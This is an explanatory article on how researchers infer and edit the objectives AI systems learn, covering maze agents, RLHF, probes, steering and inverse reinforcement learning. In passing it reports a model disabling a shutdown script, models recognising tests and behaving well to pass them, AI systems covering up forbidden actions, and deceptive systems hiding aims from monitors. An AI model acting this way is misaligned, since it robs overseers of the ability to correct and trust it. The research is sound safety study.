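# Reading and editing the learned objectives of AI systems

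## What does it mean to read an objective off an AI system?

Developers of modern AI systems choose how to score a neural network's outputs, and a training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside the network, often billions of them, until the outputs score well. Knowing how the scoring works does not tell the developers what the finished system pursues, and nobody writes that down. Reading an objective off an AI system means working out, after training, what the system pursues and stating the answer in a form that people can check. Editing the objective means changing the system so that it pursues something else.

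The standard small example is a mouse in a maze. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to steer a cartoon mouse through randomly generated mazes, with a reward for reaching a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When the researchers moved it to random places, the mouse could still navigate new mazes, but it ignored the cheese and went to the corner. A related network, trained with the cheese anywhere in a five-by-five block in that corner, did not always choose the corner over the cheese. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tested it in mazes where it had to choose between the two, and it reached the cheese in about 71% of them.

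The reward for cheese was the *training objective*, the reward or loss that developers use to train a system. Heading for the corner was, as far as anyone could tell from the system's behaviour, the *learned objective*, which is what the trained system actually pursues. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) made this distinction and cautioned that, although training optimises every AI system for something, further evidence is needed to show that the system itself optimises for anything.

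Langosco and colleagues call the mouse's failure *goal misgeneralisation*. It occurs when an agent in new surroundings still acts capably but earns little reward because it appears to optimise a different reward from the one its developers set. A mouse that bumped into walls would show a failure of capability instead. That failure is probably less dangerous, since a competent agent with the wrong aim can do far more damage than an incompetent one.

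The reward was not at fault either. It matched what the developers meant, and the mouse scores badly on it. When developers reward the wrong thing, by contrast, the system scores highly and still disappoints them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes AI systems that, after training on feedback about their answers, got better at convincing people they were right without getting more answers right.

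In the training mazes, a cheese-seeker and a corner-seeker take the same path and collect the same reward, so which one emerges depends on which is easier to learn. In a second game, CoinRun, the same team trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran right and generally ignored it. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. This fix is easy, but only for someone who already suspects that the coin's position is the cause. Sometimes the reward doesn't settle what the right aim would be. The team trained another mouse to reach a yellow line, which left open whether colour or shape mattered, and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It usually went for the gem, in 89% of the cases they counted.

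Language models do this too. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten sample dialogues about expressions such as x + y − 3. In each one, the computer asked the user for the values of the two unknowns and then gave the answer. When given an expression with no unknowns, Gopher still asked a question first, such as "What's 6?"

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built an extreme case. They taught a small language model to answer as one of two characters. Alice answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and Bob does the reverse. Reinforcement learning on label A alone then raised accuracy there from 40% to 63%, but accuracy on the same questions under label B fell from 40% to zero. The model could still answer the questions,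 but training had selected Alice, who refuses them under label B. The set-up is contrived, as its designers admit, but it shows that a model can improve on its training score while failing completely elsewhere.

### Rewards, policies and returns

Reinforcement learning is training by trial, error and reward. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains its basic terms with a thermostat that has to hold a room at 70°F. The state is the current temperature, and the actions are heater on and heater off. A *policy* is the rule that maps a situation to probabilities of actions. The thermostat's policy could be "on below 70, otherwise off", while the mouse's policy is a neural network. A *reward function* assigns a number to states, actions or outputs, with higher numbers for more desirable ones. The thermostat earns one point whenever the room is within two degrees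 of the target.

Rewards arrive over time, so the quantity that training pushes up is the *expected return* of a policy $\pi$:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and the action at step $t$, $r$ is the reward function and $T$ is the number of steps. The $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over possible outcomes, since both the policy and the world can be partly random. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number from 0 to 1, shrinks later rewards. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, a coin worth 10 points counts for about 3.5 when it is ten steps away, so shorter routes score better.

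Nobody knows how to write a reward function for a helpful answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or *RLHF*, gets round this by learning one from people's judgements. It has three steps:

1. Developers train a language model to follow instructions, largely by imitation of good answers.
2. They collect people's preferences between alternative answers and use them to fit a *reward model*, a network that predicts which outputs people prefer.
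3. They use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

An episode is normally one prompt and one answer, so implementations usually set the discount factor to 1. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) applied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT. OpenAI then trained ChatGPT in nearly the same way. Developers now combine RLHF with other training, including reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer.

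RLHF makes objectives harder to identify because the reward comes from a neural network, and nobody wrote down what that network rewards. Someone who worked out exactly what it rewards would know the training objective, but would still have to find out what the language model learned to pursue.

### Where the evidence comes from

Evidence about a learned objective can come from the system's behaviour, its internals, or its own statements. The maze experiments used behaviour. Researchers changed the situation, watched what the agent did, and asked which aim would explain it. Inverse reinforcement learning does this mathematically, by inferring a reward function from observed behaviour.

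One can also ask a language model what its objective is, but training shapes its answers too. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that must answer questions, some of them about facts its developers cannot observe. If the developers' feedback in training is always correct, an agent that reports what it believes and an agent that reports what the evaluators would accept give the same answers and receive the same feedback. Friedl and colleagues use this to prove that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on behaviour is guaranteed to produce the honest agent, though such training may still do so. Their proof concerns questions about the outside world, but evaluators also seem unable to check a system's own aims directly.

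The remaining option is to look inside the network at its *activations*. An activation is the list of numbers a network computes at one layer and one position while processing an input. In the maze network, a single layer's activations contain 32,768 numbers. Reading them one at a time reveals little because a single unit tends to respond to several unrelated things, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) explains.

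A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict a property from activations, such as whether the cheese is to the left. If it succeeds on new inputs, the activations contain that information in a form that a simple calculation can extract. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) stresses that this finding is specific to the kind of probe used. The usual probe is linear, meaning that it takes a weighted sum of the activations, and it can miss structure that a more flexible probe recovers.

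To use a probe, someone must first guess which property to look for, but a *sparse autoencoder* doesn't require that guess. It is a second network that breaks an activation into many features, only a few of which are active at once, and then rebuilds the activation from those few. Typical versions have between 16,384 and 262,144 features, according to *DECODE* (2026), which is far too many for people to inspect by hand. Researchers label the features afterwards, often by having a language model describe the texts on which a feature is most active, and the labels can be wrong. Rebuilding the activation also loses information. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* reports that when GPT-4 ran on activations rebuilt by a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features, it predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

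*Steering* means adding a vector to a model's activation while it runs, to change the model's behaviour, whereas probes and sparse autoencoders only describe activations. The vector is a list of numbers of the same length as the activation. It can be the direction that a sparse autoencoder has learned for one feature, and a multiplier sets its strength.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Someone who announces that they have found an AI system's objective might mean any of these:

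- A reward function fits the system's behaviour.
- The system represents a goal internally.
- People can understand the description of that goal.
- Changing the thing described changes the behaviour.

A good fit to a system's behaviour is weak evidence of what is inside it. Lambert's reward, a point for being within two degrees of 70, fits the thermostat's behaviour well, but the thermostat's rule only compares the temperature with 70 and contains no reward or two-degree band. Shah and colleagues accept this, and their definition of goal misgeneralisation does not require the model to have any internal representation of a goal.

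Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, give probably the best recent evidence that a reward-like summary can fit an agent's behaviour. They trained 108 maze agents, each on one or two goal objects in turn, and then let every agent choose between objects in 276 pairings. In about 90% of the pairings held back from the fit, a single score per object correctly predicted which one an agent would pick more often. Training had never required this consistency, and values from the first stage persisted after the second. Such a summary therefore describes these agents well, but it would work equally well whether the network stores a ranking of objects or just reacts more strongly to some shapes than to others.

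Looking inside an AI system can also suggest the wrong goal. The CoinRun agent has two parts, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates future reward. Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level permeable and found that the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall. Reading the objective off the critic would therefore have suggested that the agent was trying to reach the wall, but the actor ran straight through it all 114 times.

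A network can contain information that it does not use. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truth in Google's language model Gemma-2-9B while the model was instructed to answer true-or-false questions wrongly. They used a sparse autoencoder to list the features that the probe weighted most and the features to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Only about 12% overlapped. Removing features on both lists flipped up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for the same number of features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for the same number of random features. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap in Qwen3 14B, where directions that often revealed how concepts were related had only a weak effect on the model's output.

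Even if a network holds a goal and acts on it, people may have no words for that goal. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* describes a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. The network used a Fourier transform, which breaks signals into waves, rather than adding and carrying as a person would. Researchers understood this only in retrospect, even though the task had a known right answer, which an unknown objective would not have.

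A readable label is a poor guide to what an edit will do. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) steered a feature of the small model Qwen3-1.7B that was labelled "AI self-disclaimer" based on the texts that activate it most. Before steering, 87.5% of answers to questions about the model's identity contained a disclaimer. Turning the feature up to the highest setting eliminated the disclaimers, although the label implied it would produce more. Partway there, the model adopted the voice of a contemplative philosopher. Some of Qwen's text had begun to degenerate at that strength, so this case alone is not clear evidence. But in Gemma-2-2B, turning a similar feature down replaced the disclaimers with a collective "we", and the text stayed coherent. Similarly, when Tiwari and colleagues removed 16 of their shared "truth" features, 86 answers changed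 from True to False and only 4 changed the other way, and the model became no more accurate.

A system's behaviour can also change without anyone having read its objective. Training on the few levels with a misplaced coin greatly improved the CoinRun agent, and nobody needed to know where in the network its objective was represented, or whether it was represented at all. An edit to the network therefore supports a description of the objective only if behaviour changes as the description predicts and edits of the same size elsewhere in the network do not have the same effect.

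## Why would an explicit objective make an AI easier to oversee?

Langosco and colleagues could repair the CoinRun agent cheaply because they already suspected what was wrong with it. For an AI system that writes software or runs a company's accounts, nobody can list in advance all the situations in which it might go wrong, let alone test them. An explicit objective is attractive because one statement might do the work of that list. The argument has three premises:

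- An objective predicts what a system will do in situations that nobody has tested.
- Overseers can check the objective before they deploy the system.
- Changing the objective repairs many behaviours at once.

The second premise is probably the weakest, because a check is only as reliable as the reading it uses, and nobody can yet show that a reading is complete.

### Does an objective predict behaviour?

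An overseer who knows that the mouse goes to the upper right corner can predict its route through any maze it can solve, including mazes that nobody has drawn yet. The overseer couldn't make those predictions from a long record of the mouse's past routes.

Knowing an AI's aim is not enough to predict its behaviour, though. An assistant that aims to help can still do harm if it misunderstands the request. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes a case in which Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The model was working through maths problems at a command line, and it had been told that asking for the next problem would lead to a shutdown before it had finished them all. The team read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused, because it could not both finish the problems and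 allow the shutdown, and was not trying to preserve itself. When the researchers added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied.

Anyone who had recorded "pursues its own survival" as the model's objective would have predicted the opposite. Even a better guess, such as "follows its instructions", would not have been enough for someone who didn't know how the model ranked two conflicting instructions. The premise therefore holds only for someone who also knows what the system believes about its situation and what it can do.

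### Can overseers check an objective before deployment?

Developers usually check a model by testing its behaviour, which stops working when the model recognises the tests. Anthropic's alignment tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found a misalignment rate of 0%. According to Google DeepMind, the model had become much better at noticing tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness, derived from a single contrasting pair of prompts, the rate rose to roughly 8%. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes believed it was being tested during their pre-release audit but did not mention it.

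So a model's internals can reveal things that a behavioural test misses. But the Sonnet researchers weakened the model's awareness of the test and then counted bad behaviour as usual, without reading an objective.

The alignment researchers Paul Colognese and Arun Jose want to check an AI system's objectives directly, and they propose developing tools to detect, interpret and modify them. They define an internal objective as the criterion that a system's action-selection mechanism uses to choose actions that lead to a target outcome. In a chess engine that searches through possible moves, the criterion is the evaluation function it uses to identify promising ones. In a thermostat, it is the stored number for the ideal temperature. A system can have an objective in this sense without planning, although Colognese and Jose expect the criterion to be easier to find in systems that do plan.

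One method for detecting an objective starts from the information the objective must contain. An AI system trying to remove its off-switch must keep track of where the switch is and how people guard it. An overseer could vary those details in the system's inputs and see which activations change with them. If activations in the part of the network that selects actions closely track the off-switch, the overseer has a reason to intervene. A government with access to such readings could also regulate which objectives companies may instil.

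But a system also keeps track of many things that it does not pursue. Colognese and Jose trained probes on the maze networks and, as they had predicted, could read the cheese's position from the later layers of a cheese-seeking network. They could also read the mouse's position there, which the network needs to find a route but is not its goal. They acknowledge that their theory cannot yet distinguish an objective from the other information that goes into a choice. They also had no method for locating the part of the network that makes the choice.

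Colognese has argued that overseers could keep control of an AI system if they could detect every objective, judge its consequences and shut the system down in time. This is close to true by definition, because these conditions assume most of what control requires. Detecting every objective would be hard. Judging them would also be hard, because a forecast of the system's effects might show happy people but not that the system had forced them to look happy. Objectives might also change after release, so one check before deployment would not be enough. More modestly, Colognese suggests running only systems whose objectives people can evaluate, and shutting a system down once it starts to pursue anything else. That avoids some of the difficult judgements but still requires detecting every objective.

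A deceptive system might also hide its objectives from the tools. Colognese accepts this, but replies that overseers would have to detect the aim of deceiving them before the system becomes capable of hiding it. This is reasonable but demanding, because the tools would have to work throughout training, on aims that are only half-formed. Developers also can't safely use the detector's findings as a training signal and keep training until it finds nothing. Google DeepMind's team warns that enough training pressure breaks every method that uses a model's internals to influence training.

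### Would one change repair many behaviours?

Developers can already repair faults one at a time without reading any objective. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents built with Claude Opus 4.8 devise training methods to reduce ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods significantly reduced the faults they targeted, and the gains carried over to a benchmark the agents had not optimised for and to models up to 4.7 times larger. They also outperformed the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours on the same problem.

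However, all ten faults came with benchmarks, so somebody had already noticed and measured them. Editing the objective might also repair faults that nobody has noticed, which ordinary training does not reliably do. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes for Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. But *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers, reports that alignment training does generalise when it teaches models the reasons for a behaviour across diverse contexts. Broad repairs are therefore possible without reading the objective, though reading it might be the most direct route.

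John Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposed the simplest version, which he called "Just Retarget the Search". It assumes that training produces a general-purpose search process, meaning a part of the network that accepts any goal and works out how to reach it, much as a route planner accepts any destination. With good enough interpretability tools, developers would then do the following:

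1. Find the search process inside the network.
2. Find the slot that holds its current target.
3. Write in a new target, such as "what the user intends", in terms of the network's own concepts.

The last step also depends on the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that AI systems come to use roughly the same concepts as people. If they do, the network would have something corresponding to "what the user intends".

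If the plan worked, developers would set the learned objective directly, which would close the gap between it and the training objective that alignment researchers call the inner alignment problem. Wentworth expects that developers would have to repeat the edit during training, while the search is still forming, because otherwise the system might become misaligned before they edited it. They would also still have to choose the right target, because if an edit affects all of a system's behaviour, a mistake in it will too. Wentworth thinks that a slightly wrong target in a superintelligent system would be fatal, and he does not consider the plan robust enough to try on one.

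Rohin Shah, one of the researchers behind the Gopher experiment, raised two main objections in the comments. The first was that the systems people should worry about probably won't contain such a search. A model that can perform $10^{15}$ operations cannot look through $10^{100}$ plans. It might compare ten plans, or a million, but then most of the work would be coming up with those plans, and changing the criterion for choosing among them may not make much difference.

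Wentworth answered that a search need not try every option. Search programs use heuristics, rules of thumb about which options look promising, and can generate them by ignoring some of a problem's constraints. For example, ignoring a maze's walls makes it easy to solve and gives straight-line distance as a heuristic. That heuristic helps with getting between any two points in the maze, so it depends on the maze and not on the goal.

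Shah asked why training would keep the heuristics general if the system only ever serves one goal. Wentworth replied that a capable system keeps splitting its problem into smaller ones and running the same search on each. People do this too. In a single job, one person Wentworth knew had found housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipped books internationally by Christmas. Developers would replace only the target of the outermost search, and the system would keep setting the targets of the smaller searches. Shah agreed that a trained system could plausibly have this structure, and saw no strong reason why retargeting would fail on it. He still expected real systems to rely more on skills tuned to their training than on search.

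Modern language models offer some support for both views. The same network can plan a holiday or debug a program depending on its prompt, which suggests that much of its competence is not tied to one goal. But a prompt supplies only the current task, and overseers worry more about what determines which tasks the model takes up and when it drops them. Shah had also asked about this. If part of the system determines what it searches for, it is unclear whether developers could replace that part with a fixed target without crippling the system.

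Another commenter worried that a retargeted AI system might lose out to systems that nobody had edited, because its heuristics would still be specialised for its old objective. The chess program Stockfish, for example, combines search with heuristics specialised for winning. If someone retargeted it to collect as many pawns as possible, its tables of solved endgames would be useless. A third commenter replied that developers with good enough tools could probably retarget all the relevant systems, which would then be inefficient but adequate.

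Shah's second objection is harder to answer. If the tools cannot find the search and its target, there is nothing to retarget, whereas other safety schemes can use much weaker evidence. In debate, for example, where two AI systems argue against each other, one could point out that its opponent is thinking about making pathogens, even if the tools reveal only whether particular neurons are active. Wentworth agreed that this was one of the cruxes. The closest reply came from a commenter, who suggested that if developers could read the target but not rewrite it, they could restart training with adjustments and check the target again. This requires less of the tools, but they would still have to find the search and read its target correctly.

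### What interpretability teams now aim at

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both moved their interpretability teams towards work that can use partial readings. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced that it had turned away from completely reverse engineering neural networks and now picks concrete safety problems and measures its progress on them. The team was disappointed by its progress on the older goal and saw several obstacles. Sparse autoencoders still lose information, and there is no sign that this will change. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts often compensate, which makes the experiment hard to interpret. Current AI systems also act through long chains of reasoning and tool use, while most interpretability methods examine a single pass through the network.

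In a companion piece, Google DeepMind's team describes interpretability as excellent at producing qualitative insights but "weak at being complete or precise". The team therefore wants to investigate particular incidents, such as a model inserting a security flaw into monitoring code, to establish whether the model was scheming or confused. It calls this "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration". One of its example tasks is still to extract a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into a model, but the team no longer counts on knowing everything. Introducing a July 2025 interview with the team's leader, Neel Nanda, Wiblin describes the hope as picking up 90% of the concepts a model is using 90% of the time, with other techniques filling in the gaps.

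Anthropic's team used to focus mainly on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. In December 2026, Lindsey emphasized research likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now concentrates on monitoring misalignment that a model does not put into words and on finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside some basic science. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people may catch less by reading what it writes. Another is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know why.

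The full oversight argument requires showing that a system pursues one particular thing and nothing else, which neither programme is designed to do. A partial reading can still expose a dangerous aim, show that a test result is unreliable, or help explain a fault. Overseers who find a dangerous aim have good reason to hold the system back, but failing to find one is little evidence that the system is safe to release.

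Some researchers think the retreat from more ambitious goals has gone too far. One critic, commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, complained that large parts of AI safety no longer even aspire to solve misalignment. The DeepMind team agrees that some of the field should keep doing curiosity-driven research, and does not rule out that the ambitious goals could work with time.

A complete description of a network would be more achievable than the DeepMind team supposed if the wider theory in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) is right. The paper presents that theory as a working hypothesis. Researchers had concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, partly because almost no neuron in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model, made sense. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, found that ordinary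 improvements to the architecture make 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret, with no change in the model's size or training data. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* also reports that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Someone would still have to work out what objective the neurons produce together, since every neuron in a corner-seeking mouse might be interpretable even if none of them represented the corner.

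## Can behaviour alone show what an agent is pursuing?

An agent's behaviour can rule out many objectives, but identifying a single one also requires an assumption about how the agent turns its objective into actions. Small mistakes in that assumption can lead the observer to infer the wrong objective.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the field that studies this problem. It runs ordinary reinforcement learning backwards, starting with observed behaviour and looking for a reward function that would explain it. The control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked a version of the question in 1964, economists took it up in the 1970s, and the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave it its standard form in 2000. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Ng and Russell wanted to model how people and animals learn, and to obtain reward functions for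 building capable artificial agents. They argued that the reward function is often a much shorter description of the behaviour, which is a reason to look for it rather than simply train a machine to copy the behaviour.

An engineer who wants a car to drive well can use any reward function that produces good driving, even if it doesn't match what the human driver cared about, but someone who wants to know what an AI system pursues needs the one the system is responding to. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) explain why in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. A reward function that fits the agent's behaviour lets an observer imitate it in its present surroundings, but predicting what it will do in different surroundings may require the specific reward it is responding to. Overseers want to know the objective so that they can make that kind of prediction. This makes *identifiability*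 important, meaning whether the available evidence singles out one reward function or leaves several that fit equally well.

### Several rewards fit the same behaviour

Suppose, generously, that the agent is perfectly rational and that the observer knows its whole policy and exactly how its environment works. A reward function then fits if, in every state, the action that the agent takes is worth at least as much as any alternative:

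$$Q(s, \pi(s)) \ge Q(s, a) \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the agent's expected return if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy $\pi$. Each condition rules out only some reward functions, and usually a region of reward functions satisfies all the conditions.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the rewards that could explain an agent's observed behaviour. A constant reward always fits, because an agent that earns the same whatever it does could just as well act as observed. Rescaled versions of a reward that fits also fit. In a task that never ends, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states give the same incentives as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which come from subtracting 1 from each reward and dividing by 3.

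Amin and Singh treat these two ambiguities as superficial, but the region can also contain rewards that really differ. They describe an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square marked x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps a square y on the way is also rewarding, but less so, and the agent goes through y whenever that doesn't lengthen its path to x. The agent's behaviour in this maze can't show which explanation is right.

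### Potential shaping

Some rewards look completely different and still produce the same behaviour. To construct one, give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and change the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ as follows:

$$R' = R + \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The agent now gains $\gamma$ times the potential of each state when it enters and loses the full potential when it leaves. The loss comes one step later, so discounting multiplies it by $\gamma$ and the two cancel. Only the potential of the starting state remains, which the agent's actions can't affect. This change is called *potential shaping*, and Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that it never alters which policies are optimal in any environment.

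An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 starts in state A. It can quit, which gives a reward of 0.5 and ends the episode, or go to state B, which gives no reward. Leaving B gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The potential $\Phi$ is 2 at B and 0 at every other state.

| | Original | After shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for going from A to B | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 |
| Reward for quitting at A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
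| Reward for leaving B | 1 | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| Value of going, seen from A | 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 1.8 + 0.9 × (−1) = 0.9 |
| Value of quitting, seen from A | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The agent goes to B and then leaves it under both the original and the shaped rewards. Someone who read the shaped rewards as a description of the agent's aims would conclude that it values arriving at B and is averse to leaving, but under the original rewards B is only a step towards the reward for leaving.

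Behaviour reveals a little more if the agent makes mistakes. Many methods assume *Boltzmann rationality*, in which the agent takes each action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$, where $\beta$ sets how reliably it picks the better one. If $\beta$ is 5, the agent at A goes to B about 88% of the time. An observer who knows $\beta$ can calculate from that frequency that going is worth 0.4 more than quitting. If the agent were perfectly rational, the observer could learn only that going is worth at least as much as quitting.

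But the observer can recover only the 0.4. As *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains, choices depend only on the differences between the values of the available actions, and shaping doesn't change those differences. Cao and colleagues count how much is missing. With $n$ states and $k$ actions there are $nk$ rewards to find, but the policy supplies only $k-1$ independent numbers per state, because the probabilities of the actions add up to 1. That leaves $n$ numbers free, one for each state, which is exactly the freedom to choose a potential.

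*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that more data of the same kind doesn't remove the ambiguity, however rich the data are. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result beyond finite lists of states and actions, and adds that behaviour doesn't constrain rewards in situations the agent never reaches.

### Ambiguities that matter when the world changes

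If two rewards always led to the same behaviour, nobody who only wanted predictions would need to choose between them. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) show that this is the case for a Boltzmann-rational agent as long as it stays in the environment where people observed it. Every reward that fits its behaviour there ranks all possible policies in the same order. (For a perfectly rational agent, the rewards that fit agree on the best policies but may disagree about how to rank the rest.)

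The guarantee disappears when the environment changes. Suppose an agent can again quit for 0.5 or "go", and going leads to B1 or B2 with equal chance. One agent gets a reward of 1 in either place. Another gets 2 in B1 and nothing in B2. Going is worth 1 on average to both, so both go, and we can't tell them apart by watching them. Now suppose the environment changes so that "go" always leads to B2. The first agent still goes, but the second would get nothing by going, so it quits.

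Skalse and Abate call the general form of this ambiguity S′-redistribution, where S′ stands for the next state. In their example, an agent moves on a slippery grid. When it tries to move right, it is equally likely to end up directly right, up and to the right, or down and to the right. They construct two reward functions that both give, on average, 1 for trying to go right and −1 for trying to go left. When the floor stops being slippery, one rewards going right and the other rewards going left. They also measure the difference between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. They prove that for any change in how the environment works, however slight, some pair of reward functions fit the old behaviour equally well but differ by the maximum of 1 in the new environment.

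The mouse that ran to the corner belongs here too, since only moving the cheese showed which reward fitted it.

Potential shaping is harmless when the environment changes, but it can change which action is best when the discount factor changes. In the A and B example, let $\Phi(B)$ be −40 instead of 2. The reward is now −36 for going to B and 41 for leaving it. With a discount factor of 0.9, going is worth −36 + 0.9 × 41 = 0.9, as before. With a discount factor of 0.89, it is worth only 0.49, so the agent quits. Under the original rewards, going would still be worth 0.89 and the agent would go, even though the two reward functions were indistinguishable at 0.9.

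### Goals and planning errors

So far we have assumed that the observer knows how the agent plans. Usually nobody knows this, which makes the agent's goal much harder to infer from its behaviour. Someone who keeps losing at chess may be trying to win but playing badly, or may be losing on purpose.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*, which is whatever turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the resulting policy and has to split it back into the two parts. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that this is hopeless without further assumptions, because for any policy and any reward function at all, some planner connects them. At least three explanations are always available:

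- The person is rational, and gets one point for doing whatever they in fact do.
- The person is anti-rational, always choosing the worst action by their own lights, and loses one point for doing whatever they in fact do.
- The person is indifferent to rewards, behaves this way regardless, and has a reward of zero everywhere.

Observing an agent in more environments doesn't necessarily reveal its reward function, because a rational agent with some reward and an anti-rational agent with the opposite reward behave identically in every possible maze. Inferring the wrong reward could also have serious consequences. Whatever a helper does without knowing a person's reward function, there is some reward function under which it falls short by at least half as much as the worst possible helper could.

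The obvious reply is that these explanations are silly, and that scientists deal with silly explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to show that this doesn't work. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and their argument goes like this:

1. Any explanation that fits can generate the policy, by applying the planner to the reward function. So no explanation can be much simpler than the policy itself.
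2. Each of the three silly explanations takes only a few extra lines of code once the policy is available. So they are about as simple as an explanation can be.
3. A sensible explanation has to contain more than the policy does. It must specify which of the person's actions are mistakes, and how large each mistake is.

An example of the third step is accounting for how people will pay more or less for something after seeing an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of their social security number. A full account must explain why this bias seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, not just note that it exists.

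The first two steps are fairly solid. The third is a conjecture, as Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge, because nobody has formally defined a sensible explanation. But one part of the result doesn't depend on the third step. An observer can take the correct explanation, reverse the sign of the reward, and make the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward it receives. The behaviour stays the same and the program is hardly any longer, so preferring simpler explanations doesn't even let the observer distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

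One could pick a programming language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest, but this assumes the answer. Counting running time as well as program length doesn't help either, at least if the planner can read the reward function's code. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three explanations above, but Armstrong and Mindermann expect that others would take their place, such as one that treats the person as rational in half of all situations and indifferent in the rest.

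People still judge each other's aims all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these "normative assumptions", and hope that a few simple ones, with enough data, would make it possible to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour.

The extreme versions of the problem are probably not a serious worry for AI systems. A network rewarded in training for winning at chess is very unlikely to be an anti-rational player that wants to lose. But that judgement relies on knowing how the network was trained, not on its moves. The milder version does occur. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro's interference with the shutdown script was equally consistent with a wish to survive and with confusion.

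### What if the observer is slightly wrong about the agent?

In practice, researchers choose a model of how the agent plans and hope that it is close enough. The usual choices are perfect rationality, Boltzmann rationality and *maximum causal entropy*, which describes an agent that seeks reward but gets a bonus for keeping its choices varied. None of the three describes people accurately. Most work assumes, for instance, that a person's discount factor is the same at every step, but psychologists find that people's impatience changes with the length of the delay.

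Skalse and Abate worked out which errors each model can tolerate. The assumption of perfect rationality tolerates none, but Boltzmann rationality tolerates some. An observer who has the wrong value of $\beta$ infers a reward that is wrong only in scale, which does no harm. If the observer only wants to know the best policy, the model also works for any agent that has some chance of taking every action but takes the best ones most often.

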